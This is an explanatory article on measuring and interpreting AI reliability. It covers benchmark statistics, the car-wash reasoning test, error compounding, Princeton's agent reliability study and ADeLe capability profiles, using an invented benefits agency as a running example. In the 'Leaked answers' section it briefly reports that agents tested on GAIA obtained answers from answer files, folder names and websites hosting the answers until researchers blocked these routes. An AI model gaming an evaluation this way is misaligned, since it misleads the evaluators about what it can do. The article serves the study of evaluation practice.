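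Some of that gap may come from how performance is measured. Progress is easier to see on tasks whose answers are easy to check, and if a system gave better advice every month, no obvious score would show it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in the same month that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too. The explanation also rests mainly on expert judgement, because outsiders cannot test it by retraining a commercial model without the checkable problems.

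AI systems can also be unreliable at tasks whose answers are easy to check. Anyone can check whether a clock has been read correctly, but according to R&D World, Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the best model's accuracy on a test of reading analogue clocks at 50.1%, against 90.1% for people. The same index reported AI's gold-medal-level result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Checkable answers help only if developers train on them and, for tasks like clock reading, perhaps only if the model can make out what is in the picture.

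Verifiability is therefore a better guide to where a system will improve than to how reliable it is today. The next version of the invented agency's system will probably read letters better. It is less likely to be right more than 90% of the time about the legal criterion, which is a matter of judgement.

### Cues that hide a requirement

In February 2026 people online began asking chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, a question similar to Anuradha Weeraman's about the repair shop. Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, put the question to 53 models for Opper, a company that sells access to them. On a single try, 42 wrongly chose walking. Over ten tries each, 5 models were always right, 33 never were, and the other 15 varied. Wunderlich also asked 10,000 people, and 71.5% chose driving, so the question is harder for people than its fame suggests,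 at least when they only have to press one of two buttons.

*BrainBench* (2026), a set of brainteasers for language models, found an average accuracy of 40% on questions like this one, which have an unstated physical requirement. The paper's explanation is that models have learned from millions of examples that walking is nearly always the sensible choice when a destination is close. They can state that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed, but they settle on an answer based on the short distance before taking that fact into account.

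The right answer does not prove that a model took the requirement into account. Two of the models in Wunderlich's test chose driving because, they argued, walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them causes pollution. A model that always recommends driving would also pass. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, dealt with this by asking each question in two versions. In one version the requirement applies. In the other a small change removes it, so that the car owner is going to the car wash to buy a gift card, or somebody is moving a lamp instead of a couch. The score, which they call selectivity, is

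selectivity = share choosing the careful action when it is needed − share choosing it when it is not

They tested ten models on 100 such pairs. Some of the results are below, with an imaginary model that always chooses the careful action for comparison. (Selectivity can differ slightly from the other two columns because of rounding.)

| | Careful action when needed | Careful action when not needed | Selectivity |
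|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |
| Always careful (imaginary) | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first on the questions where the requirement applied, but fourth when the other versions of the questions were included. All ten models applied a requirement that wasn't there more often than they missed a real one. The exception was requirements like the car wash's, where an object has to be brought along. The models chose correctly in 73% of those cases, compared with 92% to 100% for other kinds of requirement. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, they chose driving only 46% of the time on average. Li and colleagues tested the model versions available in July 2026, and newer models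 have since come out.

They also ran an experiment on seven models whose internal probabilities they could inspect. They varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and did the same for a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if it is near. If the need to bring the car decided the answer, distance should make no difference to the car wash question, but the preference for walking faded with distance in much the same way for both. The need to bring the car only lowered this preference by a roughly constant amount. Six models began to favour driving only when the car wash was between 200 metres and 3 kilometres away. The seventh favoured driving at every distance, but only because its preference for walking was weak even for coffee 10 metres away.

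An earlier version of the paper reported that distance outweighed the purpose of the trip by a factor of 8.7 to 38. That figure is widely repeated, but Li and colleagues no longer rely on it because it depended heavily on how they altered the wording. With neutral replacements, the range was 1.2 to 19.

Telling a model to be careful did not help much either. Li and colleagues tried three kinds of instruction, such as asking the model to list the conditions necessary for the goal, on four models. Only one of the 12 combinations clearly improved selectivity, and the improvement was small.

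A person can check a task for this danger by asking whether the most noticeable fact suggests a different decision from the one an unstated requirement would support. For example, the doctor's letter might begin with the applicant's great improvement since an operation, while the legal criterion concerns most of the past year. The improvement suggests refusal, but the period that counts may have ended before the operation. The agency could test for the problem as Li and colleagues did, by changing only the date of the operation and seeing whether the decision changes when it should.

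### Errors that add up over long tasks

Reading a letter and applying a criterion are two steps, and multiplying their reliabilities gave about 88% for typed letters. The same calculation gets much harsher as tasks get longer. If a system gets each step right with probability *p*, errors are independent, and nobody corrects them, the chance of getting *n* steps right is *p*ⁿ:

| Reliability of each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
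|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

A system's reliability depends as much on how often it corrects its errors as on how often it makes them. If a system that is right 99% of the time at each step detects and corrects nine out of ten of its errors, it does as well as one that is right 99.9% of the time, and its chance of finishing 100 steps correctly rises from 37% to 90%. Programming tasks often allow this, because a program with a mistake may fail to run. A misread date in a benefit file gives no such warning, so a system can be less reliable at a fairly short series of paperwork steps than at a long programming task.

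METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, 2026) reported in November that the best public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025, and METR found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

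This is remarkable progress, but a model fails half of the tasks that are as long as its horizon, and no agency would accept that rate for disability claims. A stricter standard requires shorter tasks. If the risk of failure is the same in every hour of work, a model with a 27-hour horizon has a 0.5^(*t*/27) chance of success on a task of *t* hours. It would succeed 90% of the time on tasks of about 4 hours, 99% on tasks of about 23 minutes, and 99.9% on tasks of just over 2 minutes.

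The real curve could be quite different, and task length is only one cause of failure. A person reads a clock in a second or two, so by the formula a model with even a one-hour horizon should almost never misread one. METR's tasks also mostly involve software. A time horizon therefore describes a broad ability and can't replace a record of how reliably a system does a particular task.

AI systems also seem to fail at long tasks in a characteristic way. Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, studied records of 22 models that each attempted 108 tasks three times, using software tools such as calendars and spreadsheets. In 22.5% of model-task pairs, the model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. For each task, Lee listed the tools used in more than half of the successful attempts, then scored each attempt from 0 to 1 on how closely it kept to that list.

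When a model had mixed results on a task, its successful attempts scored 0.06 higher on average than its failed ones. There was no clear difference in the first half of the work. Later, the failed attempts drifted from the usual path, and one unusual tool call made the next call 23 percentage points more likely to be unusual. Lee concludes that models often fail at tasks they are capable of because they gradually drift this way.

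The evidence for that conclusion is suggestive but not strong. The successful attempts kept closer to the list in only about 60% of the combinations with mixed results. Straying may also result from trouble rather than cause it, since a model may try unusual tools after it has already run into difficulty. Lee estimates that restarting the attempts that had strayed furthest would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%, but this is a projection, not an experimental result. In 65% of the combinations, the model failed all three times, which straying by chance does not explain.

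A person can estimate how many steps a task has and consider whether a mistake at any of them would be noticed. An agent that assembles ten years of medical records before drafting a decision deserves more suspicion than one that reads a single letter, even if both run on the same model.

### Small models with known answers

These causes are hard to separate in a commercial system because outsiders cannot see its training data. With a model small enough to build from scratch, a researcher can know exactly what data it was trained on and what the right answer is.

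Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, trained a small language model on the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. Bhatia generated a million random boards, solved each with a standard algorithm, and trained the model to imitate the solutions, written as sequences of symbols. The model solved 99.9% of 3,000 new random boards. But when Bhatia gave it a board one move from completion, and another that was already solved, it made a few moves on each and then lost by trying to slide a tile that could not move. It had assigned a probability of over 97% to its first wrong moves.

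The cause was a gap in the training data. Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of its solution, so a training set of a million boards probably contained none. Every training solution passed through an almost finished board, but the model had almost certainly never had to start from one. A person who can solve hard boards can also solve easy ones, because people usually learn the easy ones first.

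*Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (Tsiokos, 2026) describes training small recurrent networks, which carry information from one step of a sequence to the next, to play an artificial game. Each board has five slots, and each slot has a total. A high total in slot 1 turns a hidden switch on, a low total turns it off, and a middling total leaves it unchanged. When the switch is off, the probabilities that slot 1 on the next board will have a low, middling or high total are ½, ¼ and ¼. When it is on, they are ¼, ¼ and ½.

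The networks learned to predict these odds with a tiny average error. But on certain sequences that Tsiokos constructed, their worst predictions were off by about 0.25 on a standard measure of distance between two sets of odds. The game's two sets are that same distance apart, so the networks were as wrong as if they had the switch in the opposite position. They misread the boards mostly near the cut-offs between low, middling and high. They had also learned the underlying arithmetic unevenly. Tsiokos could recover the total in slot 1 from a network's internal state 97% to 98% of the time, but the totals in the other slots, which the game never required, only 5% to 10% of the time. Supplying the exact totals reduced the failures but did not remove them all.

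These experiments show that a system can perform almost perfectly on average and still fail completely on easy or slightly unusual cases, even when nothing went wrong in training. They don't show how common this is in commercial systems, which learn from far more varied data and whose developers add missing cases when someone finds them. Tsiokos leaves tests of larger systems to future work.

Even so, Bhatia's result is a reason to ask which cases the invented agency's system was trained on. If it was trained on past appeals, most of its examples were disputed claims. Claims that obviously qualify rarely reach an appeal, so the training data may not have included the kind of case a new caseworker would find easiest.

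### What people find easy

Unlike Bhatia's model, commercial language models do not usually fail in the opposite direction from people. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Nature, 2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues compared several families of models on questions whose difficulty for people they had estimated. Questions that were easier for people were generally easier for the models, but the models made errors at every level of difficulty, even the lowest. Earlier models had often avoided questions they could not answer. Larger models with more training in following instructions more often gave answers that sounded sensible but were wrong, and people checking the answers frequently missed the errors.

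The models in that study are now several generations old. The newer GPT-5-mini often declines to answer, which shows that developers can reverse the trend towards confident guessing. Errors on easy questions have become rarer but have not disappeared. Li and colleagues included a question only if at least four of five people agreed on the answer, and models from 2026 still got many questions like the car wash one wrong.

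How hard people find a task is therefore weak evidence about how reliably a system does it. It is reasonable to expect more errors on a letter that a caseworker struggles to follow, but not to skip checking a letter because a caseworker would find it simple. The 28.5% of people who chose to walk to the car wash show that people also misjudge what others find easy.

### Whether better models smooth the profile

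The Indian Express quotes Karpathy's observation that in people, knowledge and problem-solving ability improve together from birth to adulthood. If the same were true of AI, each new model would be more evenly reliable across tasks than the last, and a person could eventually rely on a system for every kind of task. So far, new models have shown clearer gains in overall reliability than in evenness across tasks.

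On cipher tests, GPT-4 scored 51% when the answer was likely and 13% when it was unlikely, a gap of 38 points. OpenAI's o1 scored much higher, at 92% and 47%, but the gap remained, at 45 points. On acronyms, the gap between common and rare versions of the task closed because o1 got nearly everything right. However, a gap may not show when scores are near 100%. For example, o1 sorted lists about equally well in alphabetical and reverse alphabetical order until McCoy and colleagues made the task harder by using only words beginning with the letter *i*. It then did substantially better at alphabetical order, the more common version.

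As AI systems improve, their scores on a fixed set of tasks become more even, because the best scores cannot rise beyond 100% and the others eventually catch up. But people give better systems harder work, and gaps open again there. For example, the 2026 AI Index reports that models had reached 93% on a test of graduate-level science questions, above human experts' 81.2%, but scored under 20% when asked to replicate whole astrophysics papers.

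The invented agency's task will still be reading doctors' letters. It can expect a newer model to make fewer errors on them, and perhaps to read handwriting almost as well as type. But the remaining weaknesses will be harder to find. If a system gets 1 letter in 10 wrong, a clerk who checks 100 random letters will almost certainly see some errors. If it gets 1 in 1,000 wrong, the same check will find no errors about 90% of the time, even if all the errors occur on the same unusual kind of letter.

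## Reading a measured record of reliability on a task

Suppose a clerk at the agency checks 100 random letters and finds that the system read every one correctly. The agency wants to announce that its system reads letters with 100% accuracy. How well this result supports that claim depends on what the clerk counted as correct, where the letters came from, which version of the system read them, and how precisely a sample of 100 letters can measure accuracy.

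### What a usable record contains

A usable record includes the task, the cases, how many there were and how the testers chose them, the version of the system, who judged the answers and by what standard, and the uncertainty in the result. *VLAIR*, an October 2025 comparison of AI products for legal research by the testing company Vals AI, includes nearly all of this. Law firms supplied 200 questions typical of private practice, with reference answers. Vals AI collected the products' answers in July 2025 and had practising lawyers answer the same questions without generative AI. At least two lawyers or law librarians marked each answer without knowing who or what had written it, and a third reviewer checked every score of zero. To count as accurate, an answer had to be substantively correct and contain no errors. The three specialist products scored 78% to 81% on accuracy, and ChatGPT scored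 80%.

The date of a record matters because the record covers only one version of a system. A newer version is usually better, but not on every task. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a review of research on legal AI, cites a study of citation checking in which the rate of made-up answers did not fall steadily from one generation of models to the next.

A single percentage can also combine two kinds of error. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) gives the example of GPT-4 checking whether plans for rearranging a set of blocks would work. It rejected only 1 of 55 valid plans but accepted 38 of 45 invalid ones. It was right about 61 of the 100 plans, but only 54 of the 92 it approved were valid, so its approval was weak evidence that a plan would work. The agency's record should likewise separate wrongful refusals from wrongful awards, because a system that rarely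 awards an allowance by mistake could still refuse many people who qualify.

Readers are most likely to overlook how the testers chose the cases. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, argues that any claim about reliability should specify the users and the conditions of use. Zhao also separates testing to discover faults from testing to measure reliability. A clerk looking for faults would pick smudged letters and odd layouts, and would find more errors than in an ordinary week's post. Both kinds of test are useful, but to get an error rate that applies to a typical applicant, the clerk needs letters that resemble the ordinary post.

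### How much a number of cases can show

If a system gets a share *p* of cases wrong, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* random cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. After 100 letters without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, because a system that misreads 3% of letters will read 100 correctly about 5% of the time. The clerk would need about 3,000 letters without an error to rule out an error rate above 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence.

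The 3% is an upper limit on the error rate, not a best guess. The agency would also expect to find no errors if the system misread only 1 letter in 1,000, so it can't use this check to distinguish that rate from 3%.

When a check does find errors, a common approximation for the margin on either side of the measured accuracy *a* is

margin ≈ 2 × √(*a*(1 − *a*) ÷ *n*)

At 90% accuracy, the margin of error is about 2 points with 1,000 letters, 6 points with 100, and 13 points with 20. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases. With Vals AI's 200 questions, the margin at 80% accuracy is up to about 6 points, so scores of 81% and 78% do not by themselves show that one product is better.

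Parts of a record are less certain than the whole. Only 14 of Vals AI's questions involved the law of more than one jurisdiction. Scores on these averaged 14 points lower, and all but one participant did significantly worse on them, so they probably are harder. How much harder is much less certain, because each question accounts for 7% of the score. Only one question asked for a survey of all 50 states, so the poor results on it show very little about such surveys. Records for particular groups of people have the same weakness.

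Both formulas assume that the cases are independent, and large totals can mislead when they are not. *LegalHalluLens* (2026), an audit of how AI models read contracts, reports 249,252 results on individual clauses, but these come from four models reading the same 510 contracts three times each. A model may get many clauses wrong in a contract with an unusual layout, and may do so again on every run. The number of contracts is therefore more informative than the number of results for judging how a model will handle a new contract.

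### Right once, or right every time

Repeated runs cannot replace new cases, but they do show something that a single run can't. Pass@k, as defined earlier, is the chance of at least one success in *k* runs, and pass^k the chance that all *k* succeed. Consider two imaginary systems that are both right 90% of the time in a single run:

| | One run | pass@4 | pass^4 | Consistency, (2*p* − 1)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
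| Always solves the same 90% of tasks | 90% | 90% | 90% | 1 |
| Solves every task 90% of the time | 90% | 99.99% | 66% | 0.64 |

The 66% is 0.9⁴, assuming the runs are independent. Reporting only pass@4 would make the second system look almost perfect, while reporting only pass^4 would make it look much worse than the first.

If the system runs once on an applicant's letter, the chance that its decision is right is 90% for both systems, at least until somebody finds out which tasks the first one always fails. Pass^4 instead measures the chance that four runs on the same task are all right. If the agency used the second system to review an allowance every year, the claimant would have a 34% chance of at least one wrong review in four years. The figure also depends on *k*, and the same system's pass^8 is 43%.

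### What Princeton measured

The most detailed attempt to measure reliability separately from accuracy is the study by Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton, published in its final form in 2026. They looked at how engineers certify aircraft, nuclear plants and cars, and took from them four dimensions of reliability:

| Dimension | What it covers | How they tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome, similar steps and similar cost each time | Five runs of every task |
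| Robustness | Similar accuracy when conditions change | Five rewordings of each instruction, simulated tool failures, changed data formats |
| Predictability | Confidence that matches results | Asking the model afterwards how sure it was, from 0 to 100 |
| Safety | Few broken rules, and little harm when it breaks one | A language model read through each run looking for violations |

The robustness score is accuracy after the change divided by accuracy before it, capped at 1. The overall score averages the first three dimensions. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average would hide catastrophic behavior in a system that behaves well 99% of the time.

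The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, as agents that use tools to complete tasks. The first of two sets of tasks, GAIA, has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The second, τ-bench, simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. The researchers used 26 of τ-bench's 50 tasks and discarded the rest as faulty.

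The agents often gave different results on the same task, even though the researchers switched off deliberate randomness wherever the model allowed it. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA shows consistency of outcomes between 0.58 and 0.84. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all the runs agree and 0.36 if they split four to one. A model therefore scores 0.84 if a quarter of its tasks split four to one and the rest are unanimous, and 0.58 if about two thirds do. (The study's preprint used a formula that gave 0 to every task without a unanimous result, so consistency figures quoted from it are too low. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains the correction.)

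Rewording an instruction lowered accuracy more than breaking a tool did. Most agents coped well with failed connections and rearranged data, but on GAIA the model most sensitive to rewording kept only 66% of its accuracy, while the least sensitive lost nothing. On τ-bench, most of the leading models lost little. Rabanser and colleagues think the benchmarks differ because an airline agent has few valid actions to choose from, whereas a slightly different reading of an open question can lead an agent to a different web search. GPT-4o wrote the rewordings, and any that accidentally changed the meaning would also have lowered the scores.

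Calibration has clearly improved in recent models. Discrimination, the ability to assign lower confidence to wrong answers than to right ones, has improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models do worse than older ones. The most accurate model on GAIA was right 79.2% of the time, but its AUROC, which measures discrimination, was 0.57, barely better than chance.

One model's results can also differ considerably from task to task. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists 62.8% accuracy and a consistency of 0.61 on GAIA, but 79.5% and 0.84 on the airline tasks. With 26 tasks, the margin of error is wide, and running each task five times doesn't add new tasks. By the rule of three, even an agent that never failed on them could have a true error rate of about 12%.

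### Whether reliability is really lagging

Rabanser and colleagues found small, uneven gains in reliability. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and very small on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can attempt a task in more ways.

Part of the lag comes from the definition of the score. It is meant to be independent of accuracy, so it need not rise when accuracy does. On GAIA, one model was right 76.2% of the time and another 25.7%, yet both had an overall reliability of 0.82. The least accurate model, at 12.9%, tied for the highest consistency of outcomes because it failed so consistently. If a model used to fail a task five times out of five and now succeeds four times, its consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0.36, even though anyone who depends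 on it is better off. The overall score is therefore useful for comparing how models behave, but it is not the chance that an output is right.

They acknowledge several other limits. They tested only two sets of tasks, which are a narrow sample of what agents do, and only one arrangement of tools and instructions for each. They used a language model to judge safety, and it makes mistakes. Switching off randomness may have made the agents look more consistent than they are in normal use. The choice of measures is also partly subjective. For example, consistency is desirable in a benefits system but not in a brainstorming tool, where it means getting the same ideas every time.

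They also answer the objection that a sufficiently capable model would be reliable anyway, saying that researchers keep writing harder tests as models improve, so accuracy on them stays well short of perfect. This is a good reply about the field as a whole, but a weaker one about a fixed task such as reading doctors' letters, which nobody is making harder. If two systems read 80% of letters correctly, one could have a consistency of 1 and the other 0.36. At 99% accuracy, those figures would be 1 and 0.96. As the agency's system becomes more accurate, a separate measure of consistency will add less, and it will matter more which few letters the system still gets wrong.

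### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Google DeepMind's *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) tested more directly whether models get easy things right every time. It gave 18 models 544 prompts, arranged in 136 families of four closely related questions. In one prompt, models see a picture of coffee mugs and must count those in front that have no steam rising from them. In another, they must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

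The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly in a single run. When they had to be consistently right across a whole family of prompts, their average score fell to 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the top score, according to Rojas (2026) in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*. All five scored 100% on pass@4, a looser measure.

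These results show that the best models could do all of these tasks but sometimes didn't. If the errors had come from a few families that the models could never solve, the family score would have been as high as the single-run score, and pass@4 would have been below 100%. For a person relying on one answer, 96% to 98% is the more relevant figure. The family score of 85.8% makes any single answer look less reliable than it was, because one wrong answer fails the whole family.

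Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with visual tasks than with text and symbols. This gives the hypothetical agency a reason to be careful with scanned letters, but only a weak one, because reading a page is a different task from counting mugs.

Kelly and colleagues chose their prompts in a way that makes the record harder to apply elsewhere. They began with failures that people had shared on social media. They kept a new question only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four attempts, and if a failure would have "shock value", meaning it would look absurd in such a capable system. In Zhao's terms, this is a test for finding faults. Models would presumably make fewer errors on a random sample of equally easy questions. The selection used models from the first half of 2026, and Google's *We're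 launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress in the six months since. Google also invites the public there to submit everyday questions that today's models still get wrong, so later versions of the test should be harder still.

### Different scores within one profession

A record for "legal work" as a whole would be too broad to be of much use, because legal work includes many different tasks. Vals AI's first report on legal tools, from February 2025, covered seven tasks. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025) lists them, and LawNext's *Legal AI tools show promise in first of its kind benchmark study* (2025) and Intellek's *Legal AI in 2025* give the scores. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) tested tools that compare statutes across US jurisdictions. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means that the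 system looks up documents before it answers. EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* (2026) reports a test of 23 models as a first source of help for people with civil legal problems.

| Task | Result | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four tasks, including summarising documents | 73.2% to 89.6% for one product, CoCounsel | February 2025 | LawNext |
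| Marking up changes to a contract | Tools scored below the lawyers' 79.7% | February 2025 | LawNext |
| Research in US company filings | 55.2% for the only tool that tried, 70.1% for lawyers | February 2025 | Intellek |
| Answering legal research questions | 78% to 81% | October 2025 | Vals AI |
| Comparing statutes across jurisdictions | Westlaw AI 58%, Lexis+ AI 64%, a research tool called STARA 83% | March 2026 | *Benchmarking Legal RAG* |
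| Directing people to local help | Models met 30% to 50% of the criteria | November 2026 | EconoTimes |

The rows are not directly comparable because some scores are shares of correct answers, others are shares of marking criteria met, and the oldest results are nearly two years old. *From Process to Evidence* identifies the same problem in earlier research, in which each study tested particular tools on particular tasks at one point in time.

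Results for a single model remove one of these differences. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 88.51% on a broad set of legal reasoning tasks, according to Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology*. On 262 questions about US immigration law it scored 75.44%, which was still the best result in Vals AI's *Immigration Bench Leaderboard and Methodology*. An immigrant who judged its advice by the general score would expect about 11 errors in 100 answers, when the more specific record suggests about 25. (The tests also mark answers differently, so the true gap could be larger or smaller.)

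Models differ more on some tasks than on others. Percipient's *New Study* (2026), a press release from a legal services company, reports that nine of ten models scored within eight points of one another on reviewing documents. On deciding what an insurance policy covers, scores differed by as much as 37 points. If that holds more widely, one leading model's record is a fair guide to another's reliability on routine document review, but difficult analysis requires a record for the exact model used.

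Even on a narrow task, it can take more than one number to describe reliability. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, tested whether AI could find false citations in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs. In their best set-up, GPT-5 caught 84.4% of the errors, but its F1 score, which also counts false alarms, was only 55.0%. If both figures describe the same set of results, only about 41% of the citations it flagged were wrong. A lawyer could reasonably use it to decide which citations to look up, but a flag alone would not justify accusing an opponent of inventing one.

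*LegalHalluLens* argues that averages conceal the failures that matter most in law. An overall error rate for reading contracts combines claims about dates, sums of money and obligations, and a mistake about an obligation can do far more harm than one about a date. The applicant who was refused an allowance faces a similar difference between asking a chatbot to explain the rules on appeals and asking it where to find help nearby. The results on local referrals suggest checking the answer about local help with particular care.

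### Flawed answer keys

Some records are wrong because the answer key is wrong. According to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the original τ-bench airline set, 24 of its 50 tasks had faults such as wrong answers, contradictory policies or ambiguous descriptions. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)* page for all 50 tasks gives that model's accuracy as 51.6%. Princeton gives 67.7% for the 26 sound tasks alone, which implies that the model scored only about 34% on the faulty ones. Some of the faulty tasks may also have been harder, but a good part of the gap probably came from marking correct work as wrong.

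The faulty answer key distorted the same model's calibration score as well as its accuracy. The calibration score was 0.68 on the full set and 0.81 on the sound tasks, because a model that is confident and right looks overconfident when the key is wrong.

In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, the answer key came from lawyers at the US Department of Labor. When the researchers examined STARA's apparent errors, many turned out to be provisions the lawyers had missed, and correcting for these raised the system's accuracy from 83% to 92%. The correction seems fair, but rechecking only the disagreements between system and key can raise a score and never lower it. To find cases where both are wrong, somebody also has to check a sample of the answers on which they agree.

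Errors in an answer key limit the score a system can earn by answering correctly. If 5% of the answers in a key are wrong, a perfect system scores 95%, and one that scores 98% must be reproducing some of the mistakes. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* calls this limit the "noise ceiling" of that well-known test of expert knowledge. It also describes a cleaned-up version, released in September 2026, for researchers to move to when models begin to reach the ceiling. Errors in the key matter more as systems improve. A key with 2% errors hardly affects the comparison between systems that are right 60% and 80% of the time, but it is useless for telling 99% from 99.9%.

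### Leaked answers and missing results

A system can also score well because it has seen the answers. Princeton's researchers found three ways their agents could get the answers to GAIA. Each question's file, in a folder the agent could open, also contained the correct answer. The names of other folders revealed which test the agent was taking. Since many questions required web browsing, some agents went straight to websites that host the answers. The researchers blocked all three before producing the final results.

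An agent that looks up a test answer online has shown only that it can search, and the answers to an agency's own files aren't online. Testers can reduce this risk by keeping questions private. Vals AI gave none of the companies its legal research questions in advance, and Kelly and colleagues published only about a fifth of their prompts. The invented agency has a simpler version of the problem, because its result will be too high if it tests the system on letters that were also in the training data.

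Some results are missing from the published record. Vals AI lets companies withdraw their products before publication, and it evaluated Lexis+ AI for the first report but left it out at the company's request. A company may have many reasons to withdraw, and fewer might agree to take part without this option. But if companies with poor scores are more likely to withdraw, the published average will be too high. Vals AI also discloses that at least one participant in its legal research study is a customer.

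### Test cases unlike the ones in use

A record can have a perfect answer key and no leaks and still describe different work from what people rely on. Vals AI notes that it asked each legal research question in a single prompt, while lawyers normally add context and ask follow-up questions. It also told the products which jurisdiction to search. An ordinary client might not know that, so the same product could do worse for the client than it did in the test, though it could also do better with follow-up questions.

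The mix of cases matters as much as the conditions. In the earlier example, the agency's system reads 98% of typed letters and 88% of handwritten ones correctly. If its supplier tested it on a collection in which 95% of the letters were typed, the supplier would correctly report an accuracy of 97.5%. If half of the agency's own letters are handwritten, the accuracy there will be 93%, and errors will be nearly three times as common as in the supplier's test. Before buying, the agency could have worked this out from separate figures for typed and handwritten letters, but not from the 97.5% alone.

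## Estimating reliability on a task that has not been tested

The invented agency could work out its own accuracy because somebody had tested the system separately on typed and handwritten letters. Most work has no such record, and Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, point out that most jobs lack even a set of example tasks to test a system on. Anyone judging an output from such work has to estimate reliability from the system's results on other tasks.

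Using a system's average score on a related benchmark to estimate its reliability on a new task treats easy and hard cases alike. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, which scored 79.8% on a US mathematics competition. Based on that average, the model would have a 79.8% chance of correctly answering either a trivial question or a nearly impossible one. Because the estimate is the same for every question, it is no better than chance at separating the questions the model will get right from those it will get wrong (an AUROC of 0.5). The average may also not carry over to another maths test, since it depends on how hard the questions were.

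Zhou and colleagues propose a method, ADeLe (annotated demand levels), that describes tasks and models on the same scales so that results on one task can help predict results on another. Nature published the final version of the paper in April 2026.

### Grading what an item demands

ADeLe starts with 18 rubrics, each for one kind of demand that a question or other test item can make. Each rubric describes levels from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above, with three examples of each level. Eleven rubrics cover abilities such as attention, logical reasoning and working out what other people think. Five cover knowledge, from everyday facts to the natural sciences. The other two cover how unusual the item is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. A separate score measures how hard the answer is to guess, so a multiple-choice question with four options gets 75 out of 100.

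One example is a logic puzzle in which the solver is told how five groups overlap and must work out what follows about two of them. The puzzle might get a 4 for logical reasoning and a 0 for understanding other minds.

The researchers had GPT-4o apply the rubrics to 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks because grading them by hand would be slow and expensive. Five people also graded a sample and agreed on a grade for each item. GPT-4o's agreement with these human grades averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good.

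### From graded items to an ability profile

The researchers then ran 15 language models on the graded items. For each model and each kind of demand, they plotted the share of correct answers at each level and fitted an S-shaped curve. The model's ability is the level at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success. To stop other demands from distorting the curve, they used only items on which no other demand had a higher grade. For Llama-3.1-405B's knowledge of natural science, this left 3,785 items and gave an ability of 4.3.

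The same model got 62% of those items right. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest ones would have lowered its average to below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3, because the share correct at each level would not change. A model's ability, unlike its average, therefore still applies to a harder or easier set of items.

However, a 50% chance of success is far too low for most decisions about people. Zhou and colleagues also give a simplified curve:

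chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(demand − ability))

On this curve, a model with an ability of 4.3 has a 90% chance of success on items at about level 2.1. Even at level 0, its chance is just under 99%. The fitted curves vary in steepness across demands, but the model is always dependable only well below its stated ability.

### Predicting a failure and its cause

Zhou and colleagues illustrate a prediction with a hypothetical system whose four abilities are (1, 2, 4, 2) and an item whose demands are (0, 4, 1, 0). The last row below gives the simplified curve's result for each pair of ability and demand.

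| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System's ability | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Item's demand | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Ability minus demand | 1 | −2 | 3 | 2 |
| Chance of success on this demand alone | 73% | 12% | 95% | 88% |

The system is predicted to fail because it falls two levels short on the second demand. If that demand were for legal knowledge, a caseworker could lower it by pasting in the text of the criterion. Lowering it from 4 to 2 would raise the chance of success on that demand from 12% to 50%.

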